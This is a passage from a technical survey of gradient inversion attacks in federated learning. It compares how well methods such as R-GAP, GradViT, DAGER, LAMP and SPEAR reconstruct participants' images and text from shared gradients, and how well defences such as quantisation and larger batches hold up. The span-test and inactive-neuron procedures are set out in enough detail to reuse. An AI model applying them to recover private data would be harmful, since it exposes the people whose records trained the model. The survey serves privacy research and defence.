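Without the statistics, the attack of Yin and colleagues did slightly worse than the older one it was meant to improve on, though it was also run without the strong pre-trained network. The two best generator attacks gained most on faces, which vary less than ImageNet photographs and are easier for a generator to learn. Their advantage mostly disappeared on larger batches. In the batch-size test by Fang and colleagues on ImageNet, their attack averaged 20.6 dB for one image, 16.8 dB for two and 13.8 dB for 32, compared with 12.1 dB for the attack of Geiping and colleagues at 32.

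They also tested the attacks on paintings, cartoons and photographs from a different collection, with 15 images of each style. Their attack still did best, but on paintings of animals and guitars the other attacks that use a generator did worse than those without one, so a wrong prior can hurt the attacker.

Another of their tests shows how much a prior can supply by itself. When Fang and colleagues added heavy noise to the gradients of face images, the code-only attack of Li and colleagues got the best PSNR, 14.9 dB against 13.7 dB for Fang and colleagues' own attack. They explain that the code-only attack produced well-formed faces, which scored fairly well despite being quite different from the originals. An investigator who saw only the score, or only the picture, could mistake such a face for a successful reconstruction.

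### Solving convolutional layers directly

Junyi Zhu and Matthew Blaschko tried to extend division to convolutional networks with an attack called R-GAP, which solves for the input of each layer in turn, from the last to the first. According to Jeon and colleagues, its errors accumulate in deep networks. R-GAP also has to invert each activation function, and ReLU has no inverse because it turns every negative number into zero.

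Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, get round the second problem for single images. They begin with the division described above, at the first fully connected layer, which gives that layer's input. The weights and the bias gradient give the error signals at the same point. To carry the error signals back through ReLU, the attacker needs only its slope, which is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere, and the outputs are already known. The attacker now has the error signals δ_m at every position m of the last convolutional layer. The gradient of a filter weight is

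∂L/∂W_j = Σ_m δ_m x_j(m)

where x_j(m) is the input value that the weight touched when the filter was at position m. With the δ_m known, each filter weight supplies one linear equation in the unknown inputs. The attacker solves the equations and moves on to the layer before.

This works only if there are enough independent equations. A 5 by 5 filter gives 25 equations for each colour channel, and one channel of a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 unknowns, so 41 filters could be enough. A 224 by 224 image would need 2,008 such filters, but the first layer of a standard ResNet has 64 filters of 7 by 7. For large images, Eltaras and colleagues add equations from the forward pass in the early layers, which again requires an invertible activation function. Their method for batches also requires one and assumes that a single image dominates the gradient of each class output. ReLU is not invertible, so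 recovery through it is limited to single images and to layers with enough filters.

Within those limits the reconstructions were nearly perfect. On LeNet-type networks, Eltaras and colleagues report an average squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.09 for the 2019 attack, and a running time of 6 seconds, compared with 61, on an ordinary desktop processor. The attacker was a passive server that did not know the data distribution. But they tested small networks, variants of LeNet and of the one used for R-GAP, and they compared speed with the 2019 attack, which later search methods had already outperformed on harder networks.

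### Why a longer gradient may not be enough

An attacker can fail to recover most of the images in a batch even when the gradient supplies more equations than there are unknown pixel values. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its gradient has about 25 million entries, each of which gives the attacker one equation. That is about three times the number of unknowns in a batch of 48 colour photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 7.2 million pixel values. Yin and colleagues could identify only about a quarter of the images in such batches, even with additional evidence.

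Part of the explanation is that different inputs can produce the same gradient. In the one-weight model above, the inputs 2 and −2 both give the gradient 4, so an attacker who starts from −1 will settle on −2, which matches the gradient perfectly. Adding weights doesn't always help. If a thousand neurons without biases each predicted w_i x and each had the correct answer 0, the gradient would have a thousand entries, but each would be a fixed multiple of x², so none would reveal the sign of x. Jeon and colleagues report that Zhu and Blaschko found such "twin data" for large neural networks too. In the extreme case, a network has learned its examples perfectly, and the gradient is zero for all of them.

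Even a unique answer may be hard to find. An attacker who starts the one-weight search at 0 never moves, because the distance has no slope there. In real networks the objective can be almost flat. Valadi and colleagues later tested an object detector for which it changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ from the starting guess to the true image, too little for standard single-precision arithmetic to resolve. Two very different images may also have nearly identical gradients, so a small mismatch in the gradient can allow a large error in the image. Geiping and colleagues wrote more generally that the difficulty depends on how non-linear and how well conditioned the gradient is, as well as on the number of entries.

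Matching the gradient more closely can make the reconstructed image less accurate. When Fang and colleagues extended their search into the later layers of the generator, the gradients matched better but the images moved further from the originals. They had to choose the stopping layer using separate test images whose originals they knew.

Theory has not settled how much of the failure is due to missing information. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* notes that most experiments suggest gradient matching alone is insufficient, contrary to its own theoretical results. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, note that reconstruction becomes unstable for smaller networks or larger batches, as one would expect if the number of equations mattered. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit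 on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of batch size times resolution. Their proof assumes that the objective is shaped like a single bowl, which rules out twins and false solutions. Their error is also a total over all pixels, which would grow at the same rate even if the error per pixel stayed constant, so the experiments on batch size are better evidence that large batches are harder to reconstruct.

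All the attacks in this section assume that the server receives the gradient of one training step. All except the simple division also require the exact weights the participant used to compute it. The table lists what else each attacker had and gives the level of the strongest assumption on Du and colleagues' scale, where 0 is what an ordinary server holds.

| Attack | Tested on | Images per batch | Further assumptions | Level |
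|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phong and colleagues, 2017 | Single neuron or linear layer | 1 | None | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | Untrained network with sigmoids, up to 64 × 64 pixels | Up to 8 | No knowledge of the data, but a network adapted to the attack | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2020 | Untrained LeNet, up to 32 × 32 | 1 | A separate gradient for each example | 0 |
| Geiping and colleagues, 2020 | Trained ResNets, ImageNet photographs; also 32 × 32 images | 1; up to 100 for the small images | Known labels, smooth images | 1 |
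| Yin and colleagues, 2021 | Pre-trained ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | 8 to 48 | Batch-normalisation statistics, no repeated labels, smooth images | 4 |
| Jeon and colleagues, 2021 | Untrained ResNet-18, 64 × 64 | 4 | Known labels and a generator trained on similar images, or many gradients from which to learn one | 2 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2023 | Untrained ResNet-18, 64 × 64 | 1 to 32 | A trained generator, no repeated labels, smooth images | 2 |
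| Eltaras and colleagues, 2025 | Small convolutional networks | 1 with ReLU; small batches with invertible activations | Enough filters in each layer | 0 |

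## Whether passive attacks work on ordinary training updates

In early experiments on gradient inversion, the server had a single gradient from a small batch, and often the labels or batch-normalisation statistics as well. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues withheld the labels and statistics and found that the best attacks of the time became much weaker. Later evaluations varied the batch size, the number of local steps, the stage of training and the network. Most found that a passive server without a learned prior usually fails to reconstruct training data from realistic updates, but some of the reported failures disappeared when the attack used a better search.

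### Labels and batch statistics

Not knowing the labels usually does little to hinder the attacker. Valadi and colleagues, citing Huang's study, write that a server can normally infer them from the gradient as long as no two examples in the update share a class. Shared classes make reconstruction harder even when the attacker knows the labels. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images in ten classes. The PSNR was 22.0 dB when all four labels differed and 14.0 dB when all four were the same. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, which makes them hard to separate in the search. In a hospital federation whose scans are labeled only healthy or diseased, every batch of three or more includes at least two scans with the same label.

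Batch-normalisation statistics are harder for an attacker to replace. Du and colleagues note that participants can easily swap the layers that produce them for another kind. Where participants share running averages, Valadi and colleagues recover the exact batch statistics by subtracting the old average's share. At the default setting, the batch mean is 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old, so an average that moves from 2.0 to 2.3 reveals a batch mean of 5.0. The recovered variance must also be multiplied by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of values behind each average, because the software stores a slightly different variance from the one it normalises with.

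In a test on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using the exact statistics instead of the running averages raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054. Statistics borrowed from other images gave 0.040, so withholding the real statistics removes only part of the benefit. But Valadi and colleagues kept whichever borrowed batch gave the best reconstruction, and a real attacker doesn't have the original images needed to make that choice. They also judged success partly by eye, and all these scores are very low, since identical images score 1. The calculation is exact only for a single local step, because after several steps the running average blends several batches.

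### Batch size and resolution

Du and colleagues tested attacks on a ResNet-18 using batches of up to 100 images and, separately, single images of up to 512 by 512 pixels. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than 30 images, but poorly above those sizes. Guo and colleagues found a similar limit when participants fine-tune a large model by training only a small set of added weights. The attack worked fairly well on small images but badly on ImageNet photographs.

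For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues also counted individual images as leaked if their PSNR was above 18 dB and their LPIPS was below 0.1.

| Batch size | Pixel search: images leaked | Pixel search: trials in which the most exposed image leaked | Generator: images leaked | Generator: trials in which the most exposed image leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 48% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 26% | 88% |
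| 20 | 4% | 48% | 5% | 55% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 9% |

They prefer to report averages, arguing that images in one batch usually come out about equally well. For a participant, though, the average can be misleading. In batches of 20, the pixel search exposed only 4% of the images, but it exposed at least one image in almost half of the trials. With a generator, the attacker still had about a 9% chance of recovering something from a batch of 100.

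### Several local steps

The one-weight model that predicts wx shows how a second step affects recovery of the record. Suppose w starts at 1 and the correct answer is 0, so the gradient is wx². A participant with the record x = 2 takes two steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The first gradient is 4, which lowers w to 0.8, so the second is 3.2. The server can work out only their total, 7.2. If it treats 7.2 as a single gradient, it gets x = 2.68, and if it halves the total first, it gets 1.90. It can avoid this systematic error by simulating both steps and looking for a record that leads to the same final weight. This search finds 2 exactly, but it also finds a false answer, 6, which reaches the same weight by a different path.

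Du and colleagues derive the systematic error for fully connected networks and show that it accumulates with each step. Their derivation assumes that the attacker treats the total update as one gradient, so it doesn't cover an attacker who simulates the training. In their experiments with four CIFAR-10 images, the pixel search's reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. With eight images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the LPIPS exceeded their cut-off of 0.1 by the fourth step.

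The two evaluations differ on how much it helps an attacker to know the participant's settings. In Du and colleagues' test with ten separate mini-batches, an attacker who knew the batch size reached an LPIPS of 0.143, and one who ignored the steps did about as well, with 0.145. Guo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 updates from five epochs in batches of 16. Their attacker reached 0.11 with the right settings, 0.17 with wrong ones and 0.33 without any simulation. It is unclear why the results differ so much. Guo and colleagues considered even their best result unsatisfactory and concluded that ordinary federated averaging resists these attacks by itself.

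Their figures also complicate their advice to use both larger batches and several local steps. For the attacker with the right settings, one epoch in batches of 16 was easier to invert (0.13) than one epoch in batches of one (0.20). A participant with a fixed number of records takes fewer steps when its batches are larger, so it trades some of one protection for the other unless it also adds epochs.

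Other researchers have designed attacks for multi-step updates. Dimitrov, Balunovic and colleagues reported in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) that they had recovered data after several epochs with several batches in each, on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten characters. Attacks of this kind adjust the guessed records until a simulated training run produces the observed update. A method called SME, described in *NL-SME* (2025), avoids the simulation. It looks for a point between the weights the server sent and the weights it got back, and matches the guess's gradient at that point to the update. These attacks weaken the claim that taking several steps is a defence in itself. But Du and colleagues tested only up to ten steps, and they expect participants with thousands of records to take far more. Each update in the multiple sclerosis project was the sum of 250 steps.

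### Early and late training

Du and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked every network in every round, using Geiping and colleagues' method. Against VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the PSNR of the reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds, and the other networks also became harder to attack as they learned. Du and colleagues concluded that gradient inversion works only early in training. They argue that in a trained network, a small change to the image changes the gradient abruptly, so the attack's search gets stuck. Guo and colleagues instead suggest that a trained network produces similar gradients for different images, so the gradient contains less information about which image produced it.

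Passive attacks have also worked on trained models. Geiping and colleagues recovered some ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked 224 by 224 face photographs one at a time on a ResNet-18 trained to 77% test accuracy. Their average LPIPS (lower is better) was 0.29, compared with 0.41 for Geiping and colleagues' method, and the reconstructed faces kept fine detail. Training makes the attack harder, but participants who join late can't assume they are safe.

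### The order of the layers

The choice of network can matter more than the batch size. Guo and colleagues reconstructed a batch of 64 images from a ResNet-18 better than a single image from a ResNet-50. Du and colleagues found that skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to a later layer, help the attacker. In their tests, removing any one of them from a ResNet-18 made reconstruction worse.

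Valadi and colleagues examined such details most closely. Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in finding that federated learning is hard to attack. The team also published its code and tried to make its attack stronger than earlier ones, so that a failure would be more convincing. Du's and Guo's teams, which list affiliations with universities and research institutes, reached similar conclusions.

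In a comparison of two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and size, the attack recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version and nothing meaningful from the older post-activation version. In the pre-activation version, each block normalises its input, applies ReLU and then convolves, and the skip connection passes the input on unchanged. In the post-activation version, each block convolves first, then normalises and applies ReLU, with another ReLU after the skip connection rejoins.

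That result applies when the participant computes its gradient in training mode, where a batch-normalisation layer rescales values using the current batch's mean and variance. In inference mode the layer uses stored averages, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another. When Valadi and colleagues switched the post-activation network to inference mode, they could reconstruct its inputs too. They suggest that training mode makes the gradient a more complicated function of the image the attacker is looking for, because the normalisation itself depends on that image. This explains the effect of the mode better than the effect of the order, and they describe both as patterns, not proven causes.

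### Testing the path from noise to the image

Since a failed attack may only mean that the search got lost, Valadi and colleagues also built a probe. It uses the real image, which a researcher has and an attacker does not. The probe starts from random noise x₀ and moves in small steps towards the real image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx*

At regular points along this path, the probe measures how much the next step towards the image reduces the mismatch between the gradients, then tries ten random steps of the same length. The score ν is the share of tests in which the best random step reduces the mismatch more than the step towards the image does. If ν is near 0, reducing the mismatch leads the search towards the image, and if it is near 1, the search has no useful direction to follow. The probe needs about 4,000 passes through the network, roughly a tenth of the computation needed for a single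 attack.

Valadi and colleagues applied the attack and the probe to three object detectors, networks that locate and name the things in a picture. They used one image per batch and assumed the attacker knew the labels. In training mode, every attack ended in noise or weak colour. YOLOv8-nano had a ν of 0.97, DETR 0.91 and RetinaNet 0.88, and between 36% and 52% of the steps towards the real image increased the mismatch. In inference mode, ν fell to 0 for YOLOv8-nano, and the attack recovered faint but visible structure. The attack still failed on the other two. Developers usually fine-tune RetinaNet with fixed normalisation, so its inference-mode result is more relevant.

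They then attacked five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels and with a single image in the batch:

| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse, partly recognisable structure |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

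Adding a second image to the batch lowered Swin-T's SSIM to 0.108 and left its reconstruction close to noise. SwinV2-T resisted the attack here but leaked fully when Valadi and colleagues adapted its first layers to 32 by 32 images, so results on small images may overstate the risk to large ones.

These conditions favour the attacker, and the failures are striking. But every result in the table comes from one photograph, which Valadi and colleagues chose from five candidates because Swin-T leaked it most. Other networks might leak other photographs. The probe doesn't help at this resolution either, because its random steps are too weak to compete and ν was 0 even for the networks that resisted. The conclusions don't cover learned priors, active servers, text or tabular data.

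### Rounding, pruning and clipping

Participants often compress updates to save bandwidth, which may also protect their data. Du and colleagues simulated 100 participants and tried four ways of processing the gradient: quantisation, which rounds each entry to one of a few levels; sparsification, which keeps only the largest entries; clipping, which caps extreme values; and added noise. Quantisation offered the best compromise between protection and accuracy. With two bits per entry, it stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping barely affected the attacks, even when strict enough to damage the model.

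The participant under attack had only ten images and sent the result of a single step, which made the defences' task harder. But Du and colleagues accepted an accuracy loss of up to 30%, which made it easier. They also tested an attack designed for obscured gradients. Its LPIPS was 0.12 to 0.18 against quantised gradients, a failure by their standard, but fell below 0.1 against sparsification in one of four settings.

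Kaiming Zhu and colleagues report more leakage from single face photographs. Two of the three pruning defences they tested still allowed reconstructions at 21 to 22 dB with half of the gradient entries removed, about as good as with no more than 10% removed. An attacker can also adapt to a defence by training a model on compressed gradients, as Wu and colleagues did. Two-bit rounding seems an easy precaution against current attacks, especially combined with larger batches, but it is not guaranteed to work.

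### What a learned prior adds

Guo and colleagues compared three families of attack on the same sets of 64 images: searches over pixels, attacks that use a generative model, and equation-solving attacks by an active server. The pixel search needed the least help but was affected by every obstacle described so far. The active attacks recovered most or all of the images, even from batches of 64.

The three generative attacks differed greatly. The first adjusted only the latent code of a generator trained on ImageNet, and the conditions that hampered the pixel search did not seem to affect it. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, and the generator still produced a plausible picture of the right kind of object as long as the attacker had the label. The gradient had therefore contributed little beyond the label. The second attack adjusted the generator's weights and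 did recover the actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid functions. Guo and colleagues found that most values entering those functions lay between −2 and 2, where a sigmoid is nearly a straight line and so easier to invert. The third used a model trained on similar data to turn gradients into images. It worked on trained networks, but quality fell with larger batches and images.

GradViT, a 2022 attack by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. As Valadi and colleagues describe it, GradViT reconstructs 224 by 224 images from the gradients of vision transformers. It steers the search towards images whose internal statistics resemble those stored in a pretrained convolutional network. Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was the most resistant classifier in Valadi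 and colleagues' ImageNet test. Valadi and colleagues reply that the stored statistics encode knowledge of the participant's data that a server may not have. That objection is fair for rare medical scans but weaker for everyday photographs, because anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet.

Stored averages describe photographs in general, so an attacker cannot learn from them which photograph the participant holds. If GradViT recovers the particular scene, most of that information must have come from the gradient, and a test that replaces the gradient with random noise would show how much. The same test would suit newer generative attacks, such as the one presented in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), which is meant to produce realistic images without drifting towards plausible but unrelated ones.

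Some of the researchers in Guo's group have since proposed a defence. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes shared gradients as a considerable privacy threat, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier evaluation's view that the practical danger is limited.

### Two stronger attacks

Fan and colleagues answered the sceptics with FedLeak, an attack that matches only part of the gradient and adds a term that regularises the gradient itself. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues re-ran FedLeak and other attacks in the same test, using single images and an untrained ResNet-18. FedLeak averaged 14.0 dB on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 dB on faces, worse than several older attacks. When they used FedLeak's released code and batches of 16, it did much better and beat their own attack.

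They found two differences between the tests. FedLeak's code replaces ReLU with sigmoids and computes gradients in training mode, whereas the common test uses ReLU and inference mode. Training mode is realistic and, on Valadi and colleagues' evidence, harder to attack. Sigmoids are unrealistic, since modern networks rarely use them, and they don't make the attack harder. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues also had to modify FedLeak to fit the common test, which may have weakened it. Fan and colleagues' results therefore don't yet show that ordinary networks leak in realistic settings.

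Kaiming Zhu and colleagues noticed that some ways of initializing a model's weights produce gradients with more zeros, and that reconstructions from those gradients are worse. Their own attack first matches only the gradient's direction, emphasizing the nonzero entries, and then matches the sizes of the entries as well. With one of these initializations, it averaged 47.7 dB on single CIFAR-10 images, compared with 25.5 dB for the best of six earlier attacks. Its squared error was about 170 times smaller, using the same gradient and no batch statistics or learned prior.

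The new attack's advantage depends on the update coming from a single training step. On face photographs, it averaged 21.6 dB after one step and 15.0 dB after two, while the best earlier attack managed about 15 dB in both cases. With batches of 16 or more, it was no better than other attacks. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest where participants do little computation, such as phones with few records per round, and that large federations with heavier local training are harder to attack. Their main tests use inference mode, in which Valadi and colleagues also found ResNet-18 vulnerable, so the two papers' measurements are largely compatible even though the papers sound opposed.

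### Missing information or a weak search

A gradient lacks the information needed for reconstruction if visibly different inputs produce the same gradient. If only one input could have produced it, a failed attack means the search was too weak. Du and colleagues argue that different inputs must share a gradient once a batch has more pixel values than the network has weights. Single images are far below that limit. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, while ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights.

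Several reported attacks certainly failed because of the search. Valadi and colleagues' attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode produced a uniform blank in ordinary single-precision arithmetic but visible structure in double precision. Du and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, and got an LPIPS of 0.205 with its whole gradient, but a better 0.088 with only the part from one block, which has 2.3% of the weights. The whole gradient contains that part, so the first attempt already had the information. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-10 also came from a better search.

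The drop in their results after a second step may have a similar cause. The participant in that test used the same batch twice with a learning rate of only 0.0001, so the two gradients were probably almost identical, and adding them together is unlikely to have destroyed much information about the image.

Valadi and colleagues nevertheless attribute their failed attacks to a lack of information in the gradient. Where ν is high, the evidence supports only the conclusion that gradient matching will not find the image. The gradient could still correspond to just one image. In versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, ν was close to 0 and the attack failed anyway. They then started the search from the real image with noise added, and the result was only as good as the starting point. They infer that many inputs fit the gradient about equally well, which is plausible, but they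 did not produce any such inputs and leave a test for them to future work.

The evidence so far shows that passive searches without a learned prior mostly fail on modern networks in training mode, and that they are more likely to fail when an update covers more images or local steps. It doesn't show that the gradients lack the information needed to reconstruct the images, so a better search could still succeed on saved updates.

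## Exact recovery of text and table records

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Gradient matching is harder with tokens than with pixels, because an attacker can't change a token slightly and see whether the mismatch falls, as they can with a pixel's value. But the attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary could have contributed to the gradient. With such tests, a passive server can recover whole batches of sentences word for word.

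All the attacks in this section need an update the server can attribute to one participant, and all but the simplest also need the weights that participant started from. A server has both unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Only the attack by Diana and colleagues requires an active server.

### Words from the embedding table

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every vocabulary item. In the smallest GPT-2 each row has 768 numbers. If training adjusts the table, the gradient for the row of token v is

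∂L/∂e_v = Σ δ_i, summed over the positions i where v occurs

where δ_i is the error signal that reaches position i. For a token that doesn't occur, the sum is empty and the whole row is zero. If a message contains 12 different tokens, 12 rows have nonzero gradients and the other 50,245 are zero. McMahan and colleagues' footnote about typed words described the same effect in a simpler model. Larger batches and extra local steps don't remove it, because a token that is absent from all the records never receives an error signal.

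The nonzero rows in the embedding table's gradient show which tokens occurred, but not their order or which message each came from. Participants can stop this leak by keeping the table fixed during training. The pattern also disappears in models that reuse the table to score candidates for the next word, because every candidate then gets an error signal.

### Putting the words in order

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, adapted gradient matching to text without relying on the table's gradient. Their attack starts with random vectors in place of the token embeddings and adjusts them until the gradients match. This often finds roughly the right words in the wrong order, because "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce similar gradients. The attack therefore pauses at intervals to rearrange the sentence, by swapping two tokens or by moving a token or a longer passage.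 It keeps a new order if that lowers

gradient mismatch + α × perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model, here GPT-2, and α sets its weight. If α is too high, the attack produces fluent text that has little to do with the gradient. Finally, the attack replaces each vector with the nearest vocabulary item.

With LAMP, Balunović and colleagues recovered up to five times as many pairs of adjacent words as earlier attacks, and were the first to recover text from batches of more than one sentence. Word order was still its main weakness. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) later tested LAMP on BERT, an older Google model, using sentences of four to nine words. They measured overlap with the original in single words (ROUGE-1) and in adjacent pairs (ROUGE-2), where 100 is a perfect score. LAMP scored 90 and 52 on single sentences, but only 53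 and 13 on batches of eight. On GPT-2, it reconstructed a sentence about Sarah devouring cakes as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

### The span test

Petrov and colleagues' own attack, DAGER, doesn't search for a matching gradient. Like division in a fully connected layer, it relies on each row of the weight gradient being a sum of error signals times inputs. For b inputs, the row for neuron i is

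δ_i1 x_1 + δ_i2 x_2 + … + δ_ib x_b

Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it lies in their span, which is the set of all vectors that weighted sums of the inputs can produce. If the error signals vary enough between neurons, every input also lies in the span of the rows. The attacker can compute that span from the gradient without knowing the error signals, and then check whether a candidate input lies in it.

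For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with error signals 0.5 and 0.2 at one neuron and −0.3 and 0.4 at another. The gradient rows are (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.4, 0.4). Any weighted sum of these rows has equal second and third entries, so the attacker can reject the candidate (0, 1, 0). Both real inputs pass this test, but so does their sum, (1, 1, 1), which was not in the batch.

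The wrong candidate passed because it had to satisfy only one equation, that the second and third entries are equal. In general, b independent inputs in d dimensions leave d − b equations, one for each spare dimension. A batch of 391 independent tokens in GPT-2's 768 dimensions leaves 377, and a wrong token is very unlikely to satisfy them all by chance. With 768 independent tokens, no equations remain and every candidate passes. Petrov and colleagues prove that a random vector has zero probability of lying in the span when b < d. The attack accepts any candidate within a small distance of the span, because computers round numbers.

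The test by itself gives tokens, and DAGER assembles them into sentences as follows:

1. Compute the span of the gradient in the first attention layer. Attention layers are where a language model combines information from different tokens.
2. Test the embedding of every vocabulary item at every position, and keep those that lie in the span.
3. Run each surviving opening token through the first layer, and test the result against the span of the gradient in the second attention layer.
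4. Extend each surviving opening by one candidate token, test it again, and continue until no sentence can grow any further.

The second layer's input at each position depends on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so if the attacker adds a token to the wrong opening, the resulting input almost always falls outside the span. In one batch of 32 sentences, the first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left only the correct 32.

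An attacker can build sentences one token at a time only with decoders, such as GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models, in which a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens. In an encoder such as BERT, every token's representation depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. Petrov and colleagues stopped at 10 million combinations.

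### How much text the test recovers

DAGER needs no labels, sentence lengths or auxiliary language model. The table gives its average ROUGE-1 scores on film reviews of 10 to 27 words.

| Model | Dimensions | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

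The scores fall sharply once the batch has about as many tokens as the model has dimensions. Because this limit depends on the total number of tokens, Petrov and colleagues still recovered batches of 64 perfectly from GPT-2 when the sentences had only four to nine words. They also recovered a single legal text of 512 tokens without error. On BERT, they recovered single reviews perfectly but scored only 37 on batches of eight. Recovering a batch of 128 reviews from Llama-2 took about five hours on one graphics processor, compared with minutes for GPT-2.

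Taking several local steps hampers the span test much less than it hampers searches for images. If the embedding table stays fixed, the same vectors enter the first layer at every step, so each step's gradient is a weighted sum of those vectors, and so is the total. This is only approximately true in the second layer, because the weights before it change a little with each step. Petrov and colleagues attacked GPT-2 updates from 16 reviews after ten epochs in batches of four (40 steps) and still scored 95. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.

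The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. This rescaling would generally push the rows out of the inputs' span, so these results don't show that the test works on such updates.

### Whether language models face only a limited risk

Du and colleagues consider gradient inversion a limited threat to language models. They point out that existing attacks mostly targeted models that classify text, whereas federated language models mostly learn to generate it. They also argue that large models are too complex to invert, that participants often send updates for only a small part of the model, and that training batches are too big (GPT-3's had up to 3.2 million tokens). They warn that similarity scores can overstate leakage in text, since a reconstruction with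 "hat" for "mat" looks close but has a different meaning.

DAGER's results contradict the first two arguments. The attack scored 99.6 on batches of 32 reviews when GPT-2 was being trained to predict the next word. Larger models leaked more text because their embeddings have more dimensions. Near misses also matter little when the attack recovers the exact words.

The argument about partial updates is stronger. In LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, participants train a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. The span test then works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the rank of these matrices, their smaller dimension. Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 with a rank of 256, but a rank of 16 would limit the attacker to 15 tokens.

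Du and colleagues are also right about batch size. A batch of 3.2 million tokens is almost 800 times too large for the span test on Llama-2 7B. Their claim therefore holds for large-scale pre-training and for updates that cover thousands of messages, but not for a participant that sends the server a whole decoder's gradient computed from a few dozen short texts.

### Separating a batch by its inactive neurons

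Measurements and photographs don't come from a fixed vocabulary that an attacker can test, so knowing the span of the inputs is not enough to find them. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses ReLU to supply the missing information, because ReLU sets the error signal to zero at inactive neurons. In an untrained network, each record leaves about half the neurons inactive.

In a batch of two, about a quarter of the neurons respond only to the first record. Their gradient rows are multiples of that record, so they lie along a single line. Another quarter respond only to the second record, and their rows lie along another line. The rows of neurons that respond to both records are scattered. An attacker who finds the two lines knows both records except for their scale, which can be computed from the bias gradient.

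For a batch of b records, SPEAR picks b − 1 neurons at random. If all of them were inactive for one record, linear algebra gives that record's error signals at every neuron, except for their scale. The attacker can recognise such a pick because about half of the resulting values are zero, whereas other picks give almost no zeros. Once the attacker has the error signals for all b records, it can easily solve for the records.

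For a batch of b records, the chance that a pick is good is roughly b/2^(b−1), which is 1 in 2,048 for 16 records and 1 in 350,000 for 24. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99% of their batches of 20 images almost to rounding error, even at 720 by 720 pixels. Each batch took under three minutes, and they used no labels or image prior. With 24 images and a layer of 200 neurons, the recovery rate fell to 63%, because two billion picks were often not enough.

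Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR++*, replaced the random picks with a search. Their attack looks for the combination of gradient components that makes the sum of the absolute error signals as small as possible, which favours solutions with many zeros. How far this gets depends on the number of neurons in the layer:

| Neurons | Images per batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
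| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different optimiser raised the last figure to 77%, so the limit at that width was partly due to the search method. The attack also recovered 92% of the batches from updates on 150 images after 75 local steps, though Bakarsky and colleagues accepted a less exact match there.

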